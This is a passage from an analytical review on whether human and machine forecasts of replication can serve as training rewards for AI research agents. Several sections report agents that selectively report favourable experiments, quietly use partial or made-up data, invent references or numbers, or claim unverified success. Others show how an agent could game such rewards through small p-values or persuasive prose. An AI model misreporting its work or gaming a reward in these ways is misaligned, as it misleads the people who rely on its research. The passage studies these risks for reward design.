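Forecasters in these projects compared claims on very different subjects. They might give a low probability to a surprising effect of subtle cues on behavior and a high one to a plain association in a large survey. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same question, so the subject wouldn't help separate good attempts from bad ones, and the forecaster would have to notice differences in design, data and analysis. An AUC of 0.76 across a whole literature doesn't show how well people can do that, and the AUC within one question could well be lower.

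### Where experts did badly

Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, used the repliCATS method on research produced quickly during the pandemic. They obtained 29 high-power replications, of which 19 succeeded. Experienced participants predicted the outcome correctly for 61% of the claims, and beginners for 69%. Predicting success for every claim would have been right for 66%.

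On average, the experienced group expected about 65% of the claims to replicate, and about 65% did. But they were poor at predicting which ones would. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was only 0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners, and neither was statistically significant. If an agent were rewarded with these forecasts, its average reward would be about right, but its reward for each individual study would be close to noise.

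Marcoci and colleagues also describe two earlier cases in which experts struggled. In one, experts forecast the results of five replications of mouse studies in preclinical cancer biology. They had published about 90 papers each on average, but were right only 30% of the time about whether a replication would find a significant effect. None of the five studies replicated, so the result shows that the experts were too optimistic, but not whether they could tell which studies were more likely to replicate.

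The other case came from DARPA's Next Generation Social Science program, where markets and surveys each got only 50% of 22 outcomes right. The studies tested whether an established theory held in a new setting, so they were not direct replications. People who can forecast a repeat of the same study may not be able to forecast how far its result extends, which could be a problem for asking an agent to state where its claim applies. However, Chandrashekar and colleagues cite other forecasting surveys that found a positive association between people's predictions and the results of new studies.

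Marcoci and colleagues defined experience by skill in evaluating research, not by knowledge of the topic, and found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced participants. This comparison also raises doubts about who counts as an expert. The result helps anyone recruiting forecasters, but hiring people with longer publication lists may not fix poor forecasts.

### What forecasters go by

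The original p-value is a strong clue to whether a finding will replicate. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone could have matched the prediction markets' accuracy of about 73%, in seconds and at no cost, by predicting success for every finding at or below 0.005 and failure for the rest.

Market prices were still more informative than this rule. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value categories. *Prediction Markets of Replicability* reports that the rule was right for only 26 of the 41 findings in Dreber and colleagues' markets, fewer than the markets predicted correctly.

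SCORE's traders may have added little information beyond the p-value. In a comment under that blog post, someone who appears to have worked on Replication Markets wrote that the project's starting prices, which came from p-values, were doing as well as the final prices or better. This was an informal remark about incomplete results, so it is weak evidence. But developers would need to check whether human forecasts are more accurate than forecasts based on p-values before paying for them. If people mostly repeat what the p-value shows, a formula could give the same reward more cheaply, though an agent may find it easy to produce small p-values by choosing its analysis carefully.

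How plausible a finding sounds also helps people predict whether it will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, asked 233 people without a psychology PhD whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right just under 60% of the time. Marcoci and colleagues report that accuracy was 67% among those who also saw a measure of the original evidence's strength.

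In a passage quoted by The Psychologist, Hoogeveen and colleagues write that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate". A forecaster who relies on plausibility will therefore often be right, but will give low probabilities to true discoveries that sound strange. If developers also reward surprise, that part of the reward will often conflict with the part based on forecasts of replicability.

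*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that participants in surveys and markets for SCORE expected replication rates to differ between fields and to rise over time. They also forecast higher rates for the fields they were interested in. Tyner and colleagues later found no statistically significant difference in replication rates between fields or publication years. Real differences may still exist, but a forecaster who gives much weight to the field could easily be wrong.

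The repliCATS participants explained their reasoning in 46,408 written justifications for 3,000 claims. Fraser and colleagues describe how analysts coded a sample of these for direct signs of replicability, such as statistical details, and indirect ones, such as clear writing. They warn that a paper's style or importance can bias people's judgment. To reduce this bias, the project asked about clarity, plausibility and importance, so that participants could express those opinions separately from their replicability forecasts.

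Good judgment about research can make a forecast worse. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a study whose outcome measure partly overlaps with the supposed cause. The result is not very informative, but it will replicate very well, so a forecaster who dislikes the design and gives it a 0.3 chance of replicating will get a poor Brier score. As a reward for research, however, 0.3 might be better than an accurate 0.95. Developers would need to decide whether forecasters should predict only replication or also mark down studies like this one.

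Forecasters in these projects also had some information that would be missing in training. In Gordon and colleagues' data, they could see the power of each replication and, in most cases, its detailed plan. If nobody has planned a replication of an agent's claim, the developers would have to specify one for people to forecast, including its sample size. Otherwise, people might give probabilities for different studies, such as one with 100 participants and another with 5,000.

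### The cost of asking people

Gordon and colleagues found that about 65% of the markets' reduction in error came in the first hour after opening, and 90% within the first week. Later trades mostly added noise. A market could therefore close after a week without losing much accuracy, and a survey or group discussion could be faster still.

Forecasting a single claim is moderately expensive. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave each trader $50 to bet with. They had 64 traders in one round and 50 in the other, so the total was $5,700, or about $200 for each of the 28 findings. This is more than the processing cost of one of Wehr and colleagues' AI-run studies, but much less than the cost of a replication. Groups in repliCATS workshops took just under half an hour per claim on average, which is about two and a half person-hours for a group of five.

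Training needs far more forecasts than this. Scoring 10,000 attempts at two and a half hours each would take 25,000 hours, about a year's work for a dozen people. A well-funded developer could pay for that. The delay is harder to avoid, because the agent has to learn from the rewards for one batch of attempts before it starts the next. If each batch took a week to score, a hundred batches would take almost two years.

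Human forecasters could instead check a small sample of an agent's claims, or provide examples for training a faster forecaster. The data from Wilkinson and colleagues would suit such training because they include individual judgments from before and after discussion, along with written reasons. A model trained to imitate those judgments could score a claim in seconds, but it would also learn the participants' mistakes.

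## How well machines forecast replications

Machine forecasters could easily produce forecasts fast enough for a training run. The three main kinds use a table of facts about each study, the wording of the paper, or simulated markets in which programs trade. Early versions seemed about as accurate as human prediction markets. Later tests on new claims were mostly disappointing, although some recent systems do better than guessing.

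### Facts about the study

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) collected 131 replications from psychology and economics, of which 56 had succeeded. For each, they recorded the original sample size, effect size and p-value, along with details such as the paper's length, number of authors and number of citations. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might split the studies by sample size, and then each group by whether the finding was an interaction (an effect that depends on a second variable). Each tree uses a random selection of the recorded information, so the trees make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

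The team repeatedly trained the model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It was right about 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77. It correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes.

The three most useful predictors were the original study's statistical power, p-value and effect size, which largely overlap. A model that used only the effect size and p-value was less accurate, so the other predictors helped a little. One of these was whether the finding was an interaction, as only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings.

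Altmejd and colleagues also registered predictions for 21 papers from *Science* and *Nature* before anyone had repeated the studies. The model got 15 right, compared with 18 for the human prediction market and 13 for predicting success every time. The sample is small, but this is the fairest test of the model because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the results.

Even a perfect model would make mistakes, because some replications of real effects fail by chance. Altmejd and colleagues therefore suggest that the highest achievable accuracy is probably below 90%, which makes 70% look somewhat better.

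### The wording of the paper

In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (2020), Yang, Wu and Uzzi tried to predict replication from a paper's prose. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), they reasoned that researchers who doubt a study may reveal their doubts in how they write, perhaps without noticing.

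The researchers first used software to count how often words appeared next to each other in two million abstracts, which gave every word a numerical profile. Words that scientists use in similar ways have similar profiles. The researchers then trained a model on the full text of 96 psychology papers, about 60% of which had failed to replicate, to recognize the patterns associated with successful replication.

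On hundreds of other papers with known outcomes, the model was right 65% to 78% of the time. It was more accurate when trained on the text than on the reported statistics. But the researchers couldn't tell which patterns it relied on. "We're really not sure why it works the way it does," Uzzi told Kellogg Insight.

The same researchers later trained a model on 388 entries and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Their paper, *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), reports that experiments were less replicable than other studies, and that papers with more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate. Nobody had tried to replicate most of these papers, so the conclusions depend on the model being accurate for them.

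Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) published a critical letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, quotes their concern that so small a dataset could inflate estimates of the model's accuracy, in the same way that small experiments produce false positives. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the letter, gave a longer account in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). They point out that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the training papers, which were mostly from prestigious journals and important enough for someone to repeat. Even a small difference of this kind often makes models less accurate.

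The second group, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), tried to rebuild the model. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, they reported 37 duplicates among the 388 training entries, and three papers with conflicting outcomes. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy, because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data, but they don't seem to explain this model's accuracy. The published AUC was 0.74, and the rebuilt model's was 0.68 with the duplicates and 0.76 after the researchers removed them and adjusted the settings.

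They were more worried about what the model had learned. Its scores correlated with features of style, such as the number of nouns and of named people and places. If subfields of psychology have different writing habits, the model may partly be recognizing the subfield.

Wu and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan considered the reply unresponsive. They acknowledged that Wu and colleagues had tested whether a model trained on one subfield worked on another, which is some evidence that it had learned more than patterns specific to one subfield. But all the subfields in that test came from the same collection of previously replicated papers, so the test can't show how well the model does on the other 14,000 papers.

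A more careful study found that a paper's wording improves forecasts only slightly. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, compared models with and without the text on 299 studies that had published replications. A model that used only facts about the paper, its authors and its statistics had an AUC of 0.70. Adding the text of the relevant study raised this to 0.72. The improvement appeared in about 70% of 10,000 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The AUC varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a single test on 60 papers could easily make a model look excellent or poor.

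Herzenstein and colleagues also found that replicable studies tended to have detailed, complex and confident descriptions. Studies that failed to replicate were vaguer and more positive, and were more likely to follow a storyline in which a dilemma appears and is resolved. The researchers suggest that authors with weaker results may try harder to persuade the reader. If so, the model detects the authors' private doubts, and would lose this information if the writer, human or AI, had no doubts or knew how to hide them.

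A model's forecasts also depend on how its training data define a successful replication. Lee points out that Yang, Wu and Uzzi counted a replication as successful if the replication team judged it so, which gave a success rate of 39% in their training data. Combining the original and new data would have given 68%. A model trained on one criterion may not predict success by the other, so a reward based on its forecasts would favor whatever the replication teams counted as success.

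### Learning from experts in SCORE

SCORE had thousands of human forecasts but very few replication results, so its three machine teams used the forecasts and built systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems, which between them used synthetic markets, models based on interpretable features, networks of linked facts and analysis of a paper's arguments. Their scores matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

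These two results are compatible. Suppose experts give a quarter of claims a forecast of 0.4, half of them 0.6 and the rest 0.8. A program could assign the same forecasts in the same proportions at random. The distribution of its forecasts would match the experts', but its AUC would be 0.5.

A system that learns from experts loses accuracy because it imitates them imperfectly and because they are often wrong. SCORE's human forecasts had an estimated correlation of about 0.45 with the outcomes. If a machine's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with those forecasts, and its errors in imitating them were unrelated to the outcomes, its correlation with the outcomes would be 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.63. The machine would need to imitate the experts very closely to forecast nearly as well as they do.

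Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive," though he thought they might have some merit.

### A market that priced every claim above 0.5

The team at Pennsylvania State University later tested a version of its synthetic market trained on real replications. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from April 2023 with 30 claims from SCORE, five from each of six fields. The replication results were still secret at the time.

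The market works a little like looking up similar past cases. Software extracts 41 features from each paper, including its statistics, its journal and facts about its authors, which make the paper a point in a 41-dimensional space. Each algorithmic trader starts at the point of one past paper and buys only contracts that match that paper's outcome, either "will replicate" or "will not replicate". It buys when a new paper falls inside a region around its own point, whose shape changes with the price. The market maker sets prices by the same logarithmic rule as in the human markets.

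For example, suppose a new paper falls inside the regions of twelve "will replicate" traders and six "will not replicate" traders. Each buys ten shares, and the liquidity setting b is 100. The market maker has then sold 120 "yes" shares and 60 "no" shares, and the price is

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.6) = 0.65

During training, the market runs on papers with known outcomes. The software copies profitable traders with small random changes and removes the others.

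If the regions are too small, no trader buys anything, and if they are too large, every trader buys on every paper and all papers get roughly the same price. Chakravorti and colleagues chose settings meant to avoid both problems. The training data included 402 past replications, 252 in psychology and 99 in economics. Only 19 were in sociology, political science or education, although those fields supplied half of the test claims.

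The final prices on the test claims were all between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. Its Brier score, calculated from the published prices, was 0.249. A constant forecast of 0.57, the share that replicated, would have scored 0.246.

Suppose the five psychology claims were an agent's five attempts at the same question. The table shows the credit each would receive in group-relative training if the reward came from the algorithmic market, a separate market with only human traders, or the real outcome.

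| Claim | Outcome | Algorithmic price | Human price | Credit from algorithmic price | Credit from human price | Credit from outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.61 | −0.02 | +0.09 | −0.40 |
| P2 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.11 | +0.60 |
| P3 | 0 | 0.710 | 0.17 | +0.04 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| P4 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.94 | +0.04 | +0.42 | +0.60 |
| P5 | 0 | 0.637 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.40 |

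The algorithmic market's forecasts for P3 and P4 were almost the same, although P3 failed to replicate and P4 replicated. The human traders also made mistakes, but they clearly distinguished the two.

Developers could rescale the algorithmic prices so that 0.61 became 0 and 0.76 became 1, but this would enlarge the errors as well as the credits. Across all 30 claims, the average price was 0.674 for those that replicated and 0.658 for those that failed. With so few claims, the correlation of about 0.24 between price and outcome can't be distinguished from zero, so an agent trained on these prices would mostly be learning from noise.

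People can also overestimate how many studies will replicate. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, asked 405 online workers to forecast the replicability of 89 psychology studies, using the papers' abstracts and methods sections. The average forecast was above 0.5 for every study, but only 36 had replicated.

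Chakravorti and colleagues hoped to improve the forecasts by letting researchers trade alongside the algorithms. They ran these hybrid markets for all 30 claims, and human-only markets for the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology. In the scores below, a final price above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

| Market | Correct, 15 claims | Brier score, 15 claims | Correct, 30 claims | Brier score, 30 claims |
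|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 8 | 0.262 | 17 | 0.249 |
| Hybrid | 7 | 0.258 | 16 | 0.246 |
| People only | 9 | 0.244 | – | – |

The paper concludes that hybrid markets generally matched or beat the algorithmic ones. The hybrid markets had a lower mean absolute error in four of the six fields, but with five claims per field, one surprising result can change which market has the lower error. For one marketing claim that replicated, for instance, the algorithms' price was 0.76 and the hybrid market's final price was 0.35. None of the three markets was clearly better than a constant forecast, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one over another.

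### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The best evidence on newer systems comes from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public competition that started that year. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training, and then had to give each new claim a probability of replicating. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. Its entry contained the sentence from the paper that reported this result, the effect size, the p-value of 0.006, and details of the article.

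| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team did worse than someone who answered 0.5 for every claim, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The teams did beat a set of random numbers, but random numbers between 0 and 1 have a worse expected score of 0.33. A later preprint, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports a median AUC of 0.53 for this round and a median accuracy of 51%, which is poor compared with the accuracies of around 70% that the field had been publishing.

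The organizers released the first-round outcomes as extra training data, and the second-round forecasts were much better. About 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones. The median AUC rose to 0.66 and the median accuracy to 63%. The organizers' blog post reports that all 15 teams beat 0.25, while the preprint says "nearly all" models did. The blog post counts only each team's best set of forecasts, which probably explains the difference. Counting only the best sets also makes the teams look a little better than they would in practice.

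The new training data may explain much of the improvement. The claims in both rounds came from SCORE, so the first-round outcomes showed how often this kind of claim replicated under the program's procedures. But seven of the teams were new, and the others had more time to work on their methods. According to the preprint, the best models now matched or outperformed earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on the claims compared.

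It helps to divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which was very close to 0.25 in every round. The Center for Open Science found that discrimination and calibration both improved in the second round. But forecasts for claims that failed to replicate were still centered around 0.5 and those for claims that replicated near 0.6, so the two sets of forecasts overlapped heavily.

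The organizers want models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats them as a solution to the problem of evaluating research. If half of the claims replicate and the scores for each half follow a bell curve, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an AUC of 0.66 would have a Brier score of about 0.23. Reaching 0.20 would take an AUC of about 0.76, the same as that of SCORE's human forecasters.

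For the third round, the organizers used claims from a different project, on health behavior. Only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25, and several did quite badly. Still, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones. However, claims with the very highest forecasts replicated much less often than the teams expected.

The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many successes because they had learned from earlier rounds, in which more than half of the claims replicated. Its other explanations are that the claims came from a different source and that there were only 41 of them. Excess optimism can't account for the worst scores, because expecting 55% instead of 46% adds less than 0.01 to the Brier score of an otherwise well-calibrated forecaster. Like any uniform error, it would also be harmless in group-relative training. The change of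 source is more worrying, because a research agent would also produce claims unlike those in the training data. But with 41 claims, chance alone could easily move a team's Brier score by 0.02 or more, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

The competition organizers' posts compare the teams with a constant and with random numbers, but not with a formula based on the p-value, even though the teams usually had the p-value. In Gordon and colleagues' data, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated far more often than the rest, and the gap was about as large as the one between the top and bottom fifths in the second round. The formula might have done worse on the SCORE claims, which may have been harder to predict, but someone should test it on them before paying for anything more complicated.

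The organizers' posts also give scores without describing how the winning systems worked, so developers can't tell which design to copy. The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for fall 2026. The results probably aren't the best that machines can do. First prize was $15,000 in the second round and $7,500 in the third, which is little money for a serious research effort. Teams also had to submit their second-round forecasts by January 7, 2026, and newer language models may do better. Testing newer models on SCORE's claims is now difficult, because the program's results became public in April 2026 and may be in the models' training data.

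### What an AUC of 0.66 is worth in training

A forecaster with an AUC of 0.66 could be an excellent reward or a useless one, depending on which differences between claims its forecasts reflect. Suppose an agent can choose between two study designs, one whose claims replicate 50% of the time and one whose claims replicate 60% of the time. With real outcomes as the reward, detecting this difference reliably would take nearly 400 studies of each design, because each outcome is a noisy 0 or 1.

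If a calibrated forecaster has an AUC of 0.66 and its forecasts fully reflect the advantage of the second design, its average forecast is 0.10 higher for that design. The forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.50 for the outcomes, so about 30 studies of each design would be enough to detect this difference. In this case the agent would learn faster from the forecasts than from real replications, even if those replications were free and immediate.

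But if the same AUC came only from differences between subjects, the average forecast would be the same for both designs, and the agent would not learn to prefer the better one, however many studies it ran. The forecaster could also give the worse design higher forecasts because of an accidental pattern in its training data.

These cases can occur together in Altmejd and colleagues' model. It predicted that studies with larger samples and simple effects were more likely to replicate, and an agent can choose both. Longer papers also replicated less often in their data, so the model would give the same study a higher forecast if its write-up were shorter.

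## Whether the forecasts carry over to research done by AI

In these tests, forecasters assessed studies that people had designed, run and written up. A forecaster who did well on such studies could still judge an AI agent's claims poorly.

### What changes when the author is an AI system

Some machine forecasters, such as the algorithmic traders of Chakravorti and colleagues, rely partly on a paper's journal and authors. An agent has no track record, and for its new claims these inputs would be blank or the same every time. This would hurt a forecaster that had to compare papers from different sources, but it probably matters less in group-relative training, where all the attempts have the same author.

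The wording of the paper is a more serious problem. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found that complex writing used to go with higher quality but goes with lower quality when scientists use language models. A forecasting model that learned from older papers to associate complex descriptions with replication, the pattern Herzenstein and colleagues found, could therefore give weak AI-written papers high forecasts. Kusumegi and colleagues studied scientists who draft with language models, not autonomous agents, but an agent's prose comes from the same kind of model.

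Good prose can also hide failures that are rare in human papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 AI-written papers. Every system used for comparison produced papers with broken links between claims and evidence. Some papers had invented references, fictional method sections or scores on the wrong scale. Evaluations of presentation alone don't detect these problems. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviewers sometimes gave higher scores to papers with worse fabrications.

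Agents can also make many more unreported attempts than people can, which distorts the most useful cue, the p-value. If there is no effect, a single study has a 0.5% chance of giving a p-value of 0.005 or less, while 100 independent studies have a 39% chance of giving at least one. In Gordon and colleagues' data, a p-value this low was a good sign that a finding would replicate, but that depends on how many attempts human researchers typically made before publishing. A forecaster who sees only the final p-value can't tell whether it came from one attempt or a hundred.

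Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found selective reporting in two open-source research agents. They invented a pattern-recognition task so that the agents couldn't have seen it in training, and used each agent's logs to trace its decisions. When choosing which experiments to report, both agents favored those with good results on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak. The agents also sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset, without saying so in their papers.

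Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives the same group's later figures, 53.7% and 81.5%.

People can sometimes spot the problem from the paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), David Africa reviewed an agent's attempt at a topic Africa had already published on, and wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". But developers can save the logs of every attempt at almost no cost, so there is little reason to make forecasts work without them.

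The last difference is the subject of the claims. Many agents do machine-learning research, where a typical claim is that one program scores higher than another on a benchmark. Such a claim may have no p-value or sample of participants, and a forecaster's sense of how people behave doesn't help in judging it. Developers also have to decide what counts as a replication. It would need at least new test data, and preferably newly trained models.

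Some of these claims fail for basic reasons. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which five of an agent's twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of its seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a case in which another agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the results could be verified. A reproducibility requirement would catch many of these errors before a forecaster saw the claim.

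### When the base rate is wrong

The share of an agent's claims that replicate could be far from the 50% in SCORE, and it could differ between agents. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models for changes to improve a machine-learning program, then tried them. The program's score rose for 88% of the changes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 62% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52% of those from Kimi K3, an open-weight model. These figures measure how often changes worked, not how often claims replicated, but replication rates could easily vary as much.

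Suppose a forecaster gives every claim either a 0.7 or a 0.3 probability of replicating, and is perfectly calibrated on a literature in which half of the claims replicate. The forecaster then gives 0.7 to 70% of the claims that replicate and to 30% of those that don't. Now suppose an agent produces 1,000 claims, of which only 200 would replicate, and the forecaster still gives 0.7 to the same percentage of each group.

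| Forecast | Human claims | Of which replicate | Agent's claims | Of which replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 500 | 350 (70%) | 380 | 140 (37%) |
| 0.3 | 500 | 150 (30%) | 620 | 60 (10%) |

A claim with a forecast of 0.7 now has a 37% chance of replicating. The agent would receive 452 points from the forecasts but only 200 from real replications. The Brier score is 0.21 in both cases, but always forecasting 0.2 for the agent's claims would give a better score of 0.16.

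The AUC is also 0.70 in both cases, so group-relative training would still push the agent in the right direction. But a floor on the forecast would not work as intended. With a floor of 0.5, 380 claims would pass, and 240 of them would fail to replicate.

Developers who know the new base rate can correct the forecasts. They convert each forecast to odds (0.7 becomes 7 to 3, or 2.33), multiply by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones (0.25 divided by 1), and convert the result back to a probability. This gives 0.37, as in the table. But the base rate will change during training, so developers would have to keep measuring it. The correction also assumes that the forecaster still gives 0.7 to 70% of the good claims and only 30% of the bad ones. If polished prose makes the bad claims look good, adjusting for the base rate won't help.

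Reviewers have already overrated AI-generated ideas before seeing them tested. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or a language model. Beforehand, reviewers had rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 out of 10 and the human ideas at 4.83. Other reviewers, who saw the results but not where the ideas came from, rated the AI ideas at 4.13 and the human ideas at 4.78.

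The difference between those last two scores isn't statistically significant, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is. If reviewers overrated every AI idea equally, that would not harm an agent's training. But the scores before and after were mostly weakly correlated, so reviewers were also poor at predicting which ideas would turn out well. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, so the gap may differ now.

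### Predicting an experiment before anyone runs it

SCORE's forecasters judged whether a reported result would hold, but in most recent research on AI forecasters, a model predicts an experiment's result from its plan alone. These forecasts need no author, journal or polished write-up, so they avoid several of the problems above. However, they also don't use the original study's findings, which are important evidence.

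The two can work together. Suppose an agent tests a message on 400 people and reports an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. A forecaster who saw only the plan expected 0.05, with an 80% interval for the true effect from −0.02 to 0.12. A replication with 2,500 people would have a standard error of about 0.04, so it would succeed if its estimate were above roughly 0.08. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, the chance of success is:

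- 0.34 using only the forecast from the plan
- 0.98 using only the agent's reported result
- 0.68 using both, with more weight on the more precise one

The reported result alone inspires far too much confidence here, because such a large effect was unlikely in the first place. If the agent also picked the best of many attempts, even 0.68 is too high.

### Forecasts of machine-learning experiments

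The study by Bansal and colleagues is the most relevant to research agents, because AI systems both proposed and carried out the work. It used eight past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models each proposed and programmed 12 changes per task. Half were meant to improve the score, and half to worsen it while still sounding sensible. After exclusions, 269 changes remained. Five frontier models then predicted the new score for each change from the existing program, its score, the proposed change and the new code.

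Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster. Its predictions and the actual changes shared about half their variation (R² = 0.49), and it predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. All five models underestimated large changes. For a change of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 would typically predict about 1.2. This underestimation would shrink the differences in an agent's rewards without changing which ideas ranked highest.

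Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models favored their own ideas. This is encouraging for developers who want to use one model as both agent and forecaster, but the models in the study had no reward to gain from a generous forecast.

The 82% probably overstates how well the models can forecast. Across all the ideas, the score moved in the direction the proposer intended about 74% of the time, so a forecaster who could recognize which ideas were meant to fail would do quite well without knowing how well any given idea would work. A research agent normally tries to improve things every time, so recognizing the intent would help a forecaster less.

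The models' skill also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. A developer who checked a forecaster on an unrepresentative task could badly misjudge it.

The models couldn't have read these results, since the experiments were new. But they may well have read about the public competitions and learned which techniques had worked. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent forecasting errors may come from noise in the outcomes. In a separate test on three of the tasks, they had two models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, which suggests that most of these effects don't depend on which model writes the code.

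In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Their main test had 1,585 pairs from conference papers, and at least one idea in each pair appeared after the model's training data ended. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained further on 6,000 older pairs and could search earlier papers was right 77% of the time. Its accuracy was similar when the older idea won, so it wasn't simply picking the newer one.

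The same system was right for 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) based on unpublished ideas, about half of which came from an AI system. It can't have seen the answers, since the ideas were unpublished. But that result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 78%, so the system may have been guessing, or it may have done as well as on the published ideas. Wen and colleagues nonetheless suggest using it as a reward for agents that generate ideas.

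In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues gave models the first 20% of a language model's training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The test covered 682 real runs, with a skill score of 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, which track a model's errors during training, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

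These runs came from public logs, so the models could have seen some of them during training. Zhao and colleagues also trained new runs that differed by a code change, which took effect only after the part of each run shown to the models. Two models ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly from a description of the change. However, no method reliably predicted which runs in the main collection would fail. A forecaster with that weakness would be of limited use for screening out an agent's bad experiments.

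### Forecasts in other sciences

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments and calculated 469 effects from them. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects. The forecasts were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts but overestimated the size of effects. GPT-4 could have read about some of the experiments in training, but the correlation stayed high for those not yet published or posted at that time.

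Those 70 experiments covered many subjects, and some of the correlation may come from knowing that certain subjects produce larger effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments for the same outcome, a task closer to judging an agent's attempts at one question. The correlations were lower for the megastudies but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

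More recent models have done well in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of studies, most of them randomized trials, and asked for numerical predictions. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the newest papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 from always predicting the average effect in the other papers. An error of 0.053 is small beside an effect of 0.30, but would make an effect of 0.05 hard to tell from zero.

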